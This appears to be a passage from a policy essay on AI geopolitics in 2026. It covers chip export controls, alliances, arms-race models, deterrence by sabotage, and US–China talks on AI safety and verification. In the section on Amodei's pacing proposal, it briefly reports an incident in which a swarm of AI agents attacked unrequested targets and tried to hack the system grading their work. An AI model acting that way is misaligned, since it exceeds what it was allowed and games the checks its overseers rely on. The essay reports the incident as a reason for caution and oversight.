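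As late as 8 December 2026, it was unclear whether Congress would act that year. That day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed. Later that day, a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that included it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the new text was softer than the original but would still forbid using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy.

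The bill gained support after the Megaspeed scandal. ABC News reports that on the day of the bill's release, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that an electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might lose all its business in China, and flew to Washington in December to lobby against the US bill. The European Union's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Japan also has a stake, since the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

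The money at risk is large but probably bearable. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the law could threaten 5 to 7 billion euros of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 per cent of its 2025 revenue, but thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere. The stronger Dutch objection, made by Prime Minister Rob Jetten, is that Europeans must be able to determine their own economic future.

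In 1982 the Europeans defied a similar American rule and won. ASML would find it harder to defy one because its EUV light sources come from California, so American pressure would probably work for some years. But it would also give ASML a reason to replace its American parts.

### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried a gentler approach with Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain as the first partners to sign the initiative's declaration with the United States, in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India followed. In June 2026 ten more countries signed, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission signed for the European Union.

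Members disagree about what the initiative is for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Indian media presented it as a semiconductor group, and that others called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints. American officials had always described it as mainly about AI.

In November 2026 ten countries signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. It set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). The group has therefore not yet become a new CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western allies coordinated export controls. The signatories named in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan. Without them, the group can share information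 and encourage investment, but it can't decide who gets Dutch EUV machines or TSMC's chips.

### When China holds the chokepoint

China has answered several Western restrictions by withholding goods that Western industry needs.

| Western action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| December 2024: the United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chip tools | The next day, China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
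| April 2025: the United States sharply raises tariffs | China requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them |
| September 2025: the United States extends its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries | In October, China announces licences for more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese ones |
| September 2025: the Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia | In October, China blocks exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory |

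Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and appliances. The Dutch government said it acted because serious management failings could endanger Europe's supply. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to escape the blacklist. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

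About 70 per cent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging. When China blocked their return, Honda cut production and other carmakers warned of stoppages. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order. A country can thus have leverage over an advanced economy without making anything advanced, if its customers would run out of stock before they could find another supplier.

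Chinese retaliation has changed American policy. In mid-2025 the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore rare earth supplies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the resumption of Nvidia's H20 chip sales to China to that deal. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, that October, the United States suspended its subsidiary rule for a year, and China did the same with its new rare earth rules.

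The threat doesn't always work. Rhodium Group notes that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's hold on minerals may also weaken as China uses it. After China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and cut China's share of its imports from about 90 per cent to 60. New refineries take years and may need subsidies, but the chemistry is much better understood than EUV lithography.

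Späth points out that the United States exerts its power over ASML through an ally that depends on American parts and protection, while China controls its refineries directly. China can therefore act within a day, as it did in December 2024, but the United States sometimes needs a year of diplomacy.

### Choices for countries that cannot lead

Späth argues that most governments are pursuing the wrong goal. The United States and China are competing to build the best models, but other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model. He thinks they should choose their suppliers carefully and bargain over terms, a strategy he calls "managed dependency".

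| Strategy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use an ally's models | The best AI, with little investment | The ally can raise prices or cut off access |
| Pool resources | Enough compute to train large models | Members must agree on who pays and who benefits |
| Hold a chokepoint | Something to bargain with | Larger powers will try to control it |
| Use open-weight models | Nobody can withdraw a copy | The next version may not be open |

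Pooling resources across countries has worked less well in practice than in theory. According to Kahl's figures, all the countries other than the United States and China together have roughly 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, twice China's share. But they include rivals with different laws and languages, and each government would want the data centres and jobs at home. Coordination is difficult even among close partners in Europe. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power, even though ASML is based there.

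Open-weight models are the cheapest defence against being cut off. Späth expects them to keep pace with closed models only as long as followers can keep copying the leaders. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ally that relies on them may be replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

How many chips a country needs depends on how it uses AI. Späth cites a forecast that by 2030 running models will take more data-centre capacity than training them, up from about a quarter in 2025. A government that wants a few assistants for its civil servants can manage with a small data centre, but one that wants AI agents throughout its economy will need many more chips, and perhaps American licences to buy them.

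Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, is more hopeful about smaller countries. She thinks they have a better chance in the races to spread AI and find uses for it than in the race for the best models. Rising defence budgets could help them build their own AI industries, and a fall in AI share prices could shift attention to cheaper models. Her paper deliberately leaves out the possibility of artificial general intelligence. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a model that was good enough one year might not protect a country's networks the next.

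She also warns that separate national systems could be costly and incompatible. For most small countries, a mixture makes more sense than self-sufficiency. They could use an ally's best models for ordinary work, keep open models in reserve, and have local control of the systems that run hospitals, power and defence.

### Is an ally safe?

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb suggests caution about relying on an ally to share technology. British scientists helped to build the American bomb, and in 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate after the war. Two years later Congress passed an atomic energy law that ended most of that cooperation. Senator McMahon, who sponsored the law, had not known about the agreement. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained close access to American nuclear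 technology in 1958, after it had shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without American help.

Recent American chip policy has also treated allies unevenly. Poland belongs to NATO and hosts American troops, but the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule left it out of the most trusted group and would have capped its chip purchases. Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, but neither step exempted it from the American licensing rule of the same month.

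Allies gain from being close to the leader. Britain, for example, heard about the code weaknesses of 2026 through classified channels, and most allies can buy American models that China's companies can't officially use. This access protects much of their income and some of their security, but it does less for their sovereignty because it depends on decisions they have no vote in.

A guarantee of access would be more credible if it were public and written into law, since a secret promise between leaders failed Britain. Even a law can change, so the ally should also consider what it would still have after a cut-off. An ally that uses models over the internet could lose them within minutes, while one with a copy of the weights and its own chips can keep running the model. It would keep its existing services but fall behind in the race. If the length of tasks models can handle kept doubling every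 three and a half months, the recent pace measured by METR, new models a year later could handle tasks about 11 times as long.

The defence bill that contains the MATCH Act would also require companies to track chips to prevent smuggling. Tracking a chip doesn't mean being able to switch it off, but a cautious buyer would want proof that the seller can't also do that.

Mutual dependence gives allies the strongest guarantee against losing access. The United States is unlikely to cut off the Netherlands completely while American companies need ASML's machines, and it needs its allies' economies to keep the American side's share of world output above half. Poland and most other allies have no comparable product, so they would do better to bargain as a group. Even the protection ASML gives the Netherlands could weaken if the leader's AI learned to design equally good lithography machines. An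 ally that controls a chokepoint should therefore use its leverage to obtain chips, model weights and trained engineers that it can keep, while the leader still needs its product.

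## Choosing between racing, deterring and agreeing

Export controls and alliances can lengthen a country's lead, but its government still has to decide how fast to go. That decision depends heavily on whether it thinks a loss would be permanent. A government that expects to recover from second place can take six months to test a dangerous model. One that believes coming second would end its country's independence will find that delay unacceptable and tolerate a higher risk of accident or war. Rival governments can reason the same way, so the belief could cause a dangerous race even if it is false.

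### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

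A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of a government that thinks it couldn't recover from losing. Changing *e* affects only the value the team puts on a rival's success.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

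s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives an even chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 then lowers it to 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the overall risk when each team's capability falls at random between 0 and an upper limit. With a limit of 2, they give these chances of disaster:

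| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Information about teams' positions can also add to the danger, because teams take the largest risks when they know the race is close. Secrecy can prevent that reaction, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They suggest reducing enmity and merging teams into joint projects.

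The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every precaution slows development, and it leaves out theft, negotiation and second chances. Its most useful result is that a large lead lets the leader be careful. This is an argument for getting well ahead, but it fails if rivals respond by taking more risks.

### What a government must believe in order to race

A simple rule shows which beliefs would justify racing. Racing pays when

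p × w × L > r × C

- *p* is the chance that losing would be unrecoverable
- *w* is how much racing reduces the chance of losing
- *L* is the harm from an unrecoverable loss
- *r* is how much racing adds to the risk of war or of losing control of AI
- *C* is the harm from such a catastrophe

Suppose the two harms are equally bad, racing cuts the chance of losing from 50 per cent to 30 per cent (*w* = 0.2), and it adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (*r* = 0.03). The break-even value of *p* is 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. A government should then race only if it puts the chance that a loss would be unrecoverable above 15 per cent.

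These inputs are only illustrations, and people dispute all of them. Changing one at a time moves the answer a long way.

| Change to the example | Racing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 15% |
| The rival speeds up too, so w is only 0.05 | 60% |
| Racing adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe | 5% |
| Racing adds 10 points to the risk of catastrophe | 50% |
| A catastrophe is five times as bad as losing | 75% |

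If each of the four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, *p* is 24 per cent. At that value, racing is worthwhile in the original example, but not if the rival speeds up too. The rival's response therefore matters as much as the chance of a permanent loss, but governments that justify racing seldom estimate how the rival will respond.

The inputs can also change together. Very fast progress in AI could raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.4, which on its own would make racing worthwhile. But if the same speed made AI harder to control and raised *r* from 0.03 to 0.10, racing would still not be worthwhile, because 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is less than 0.10.

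The rule leaves out ordinary benefits and losses, such as the profits from better AI. These can be a reason to compete hard, but they hardly justify risking catastrophe.

### Racing for a democratic lead

Advocates of racing want the United States and other democracies to build the most powerful AI first and use it to protect themselves from authoritarian states. They often add that China will race regardless of what the United States does, so restraint would only give China the lead.

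Mateusz separates this case into four claims: AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage, American dominance would be good, the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and trying would still be its best choice after other countries reacted. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the other three for granted. The last is the hardest to defend, since an American project could provoke the Chinese project it was meant to beat.

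He also considers what would happen if the race produced no decisive advantage. Both countries might end up with more dangerous weapons and a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars that could escalate. Or the United States might gain enough strength to bargain better but not enough to dictate terms. Most advocates say little about what the United States should do then.

A temporary lead could still be useful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that staying ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His argument is a good reason to keep improving defences and to give defenders early access to strong models, but it doesn't require the United States to cut safety tests to reach superintelligence first.

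### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' premises and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, a race creates three dangers:

1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries falling behind regularly turned to military conflict.
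2. **Loss of control.** AI could produce such a large advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the AI would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so winning might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

A country could avoid war if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to conceal. Its rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Rivals that can steal the research will keep up, but preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack.

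Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The table shows one country's payoffs in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 0 and the 2. That would make holding back best in every case, which contradicts their argument, so the swap is probably a mistake.

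If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that checks on a rival need not be close to perfect.

The low threshold depends on the payoffs, though. In the example, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get if both raced. Someone who thinks losing is unrecoverable would make the first payoff much lower. If it were −50, the country would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

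Katzke and Futerman make a good case that winning alone is worth less than racers suppose, because the winner might lose control of the AI or of its own government. But they acknowledge that a government could rationally race despite these risks. In their example, building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China builds it, which would be just as bad, so racing is the smaller risk to the state. They contrast this reasoning with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the atomic bomb that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

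The argument is weaker against ordinary competition. A country can try to make better chips, models and robots than its rivals without starting a secret project to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to that. By late 2026, however, companies were using the same models to write commercial software and to develop more powerful AI, so a rival could not easily tell which kind of race it was in.

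### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower might try to stop the leader instead of catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this. It argues that rivals would sabotage any country's bid to dominate the world with AI, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage countries from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

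The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that a limited attack would be less likely to start a larger war.

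If the threat of sabotage worked, a country could avoid a permanent loss without equally good AI. But it would have to carry out the sabotage before its rival's breakthrough, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow an attack. The government would therefore need to know how close its rival was, and either overestimating or underestimating this could be disastrous.

Sabotage may also delay the leader only briefly. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and each successful attack sets it back three months. The follower needs three of these to draw level, and the leader will improve its defences after the first. The threat of sabotage is most convincing against a new data centre the size of a town, and much less convincing against a better algorithm that engineers have copied to several existing data centres.

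An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence would fail altogether if the first country to build artificial general intelligence gained an overwhelming advantage. Each side would have reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before its rival could. The essay calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more. This objection is strong if the winner's advantage would in fact be overwhelming. If the advantage would be smaller or temporary, governments have less reason to launch early, but also less reason to threaten sabotage.

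Sabotage isn't a realistic option for most small countries, because they lack the means to disable a superpower's data centres and would have little protection from its response.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Dario Amodei, who in 2024 had called for democracies to achieve military superiority through AI, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

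His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law might stand in the way.
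3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that everyone is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by November. That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. He still opposed a complete halt because he thought it infeasible and did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

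Amodei thought that if democracies slowed down by themselves, American companies could give up only as much time as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that, he feared, China would move ahead and might dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses this limit in detail.

Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead in public models was only about four to nine months in 2026. Under this limit, American companies could use up their whole lead and still not gain a year. To get more time, they would need either an agreement with China or a larger lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep export controls.

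In a June report on self-improving AI, Anthropic had recognised that a meaningful slowdown would require leading labs in several countries to take part. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein agreed with the warning but thought the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how a slowdown works, since a rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leading companies ahead.

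Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He thinks Amodei would need to explain which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how that lead would overcome America's other strengths.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control. The stronger criticism is that an overwhelming American lead could frighten China into acting before the lead became permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI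 projects if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

Amodei could reply that governments have to prepare for some dangers before anyone can demonstrate them. This argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, where a better model can be useful within days, and less convincing for military domination, which would take much longer and would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

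### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's official position is that AI poses risks to everyone and that countries should govern it together. President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 his government proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. China also promotes its open models abroad as a way of sharing the technology.

These statements show that China is willing to talk, but they reveal little about what its companies and armed forces would give up. China is behind in models and compute, so it has something to gain from slowing the leader.

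In 2026 Xi and Trump discussed AI at several meetings. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that their May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held a first AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for reporting or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*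 (2026).

Even the name for AI was uncertain. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's announcement, still called it artificial intelligence.

The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

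The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but without a joint text, nobody outside the talks can tell exactly what China accepted.

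Bessent's wording also varied: at one point he spoke of "any military decisions", and at others only of "major" military actions or operations. The narrower wording could still let a drone choose its own targets after a commander had approved the attack. Xi and President Joe Biden had set a precedent for a narrow pledge in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

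A pledge on military decisions would make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't slow the race to build more powerful AI. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip restrictions remained in dispute. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What an agreement would have to verify

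An agreement to slow down could limit the compute used to train a model, require tests before companies build a stronger one, or restrict how much research AI does without people. Each of these terms needs different evidence of compliance.

| What to check | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a country has, and where | Sales records, satellite images, inspections | Inspectors may miss smuggled chips and small sites |
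| What the chips are doing | Records kept by the chips, electricity use | Training can resemble other work |
| How capable unreleased models are | Tests by evaluators inside companies | A company can hide a model |
| How much research AI does | Work logs, interviews, whistleblowers | Companies guard these details closely |
| Whether humans approve military actions | Joint exercises, descriptions of procedures | Armed forces can change software quickly |

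Large projects are easier to detect. A project using hundreds of thousands of chips needs hundreds of megawatts, and its buildings and power lines are visible in satellite images. But the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would need only about 3 megawatts. If better methods let a cluster of that size produce a dangerous model, a country could hide the cluster among ordinary data centres.

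Secrecy is a harder problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance without learning secrets that would endanger the inspected country. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't used throughout the economy and armed forces.

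Ordinary AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. This was more plausible in 2024 than at the end of 2026, when companies were developing their most powerful models in the same business that served their customers. Inspecting such a business would be difficult. When METR, a friendly American evaluator, studied Anthropic, it had to publish its findings with most of the best evidence removed, and a company would be far more reluctant to show such evidence to a Chinese inspector.

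Inspectors also have to work quickly. If they have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a secret project in any month, they have a 93 per cent chance of finding it within a year but only a 49 per cent chance within three months. Those inspections could be adequate while AI improves slowly, but not if three months of cheating would produce a decisive lead. An agreement would therefore be easier to check if governments made it before AI could do most AI research.

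An agreement also needs a way to deal with a country that cheats. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting the race might be enough to deter cheating. A milder response than an airstrike would be for the other country to resume its own work, but this punishes cheating only if that country can still catch up.

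Export controls complicate any agreement. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks China's cooperation, which would mean asking China to slow down and stay behind. Inspectors counting China's chips would also find any smuggled ones, and American officials could use the results to close the smuggling routes. To get an accurate count, the United States might have to promise not to act on what it learned about chips already in China.
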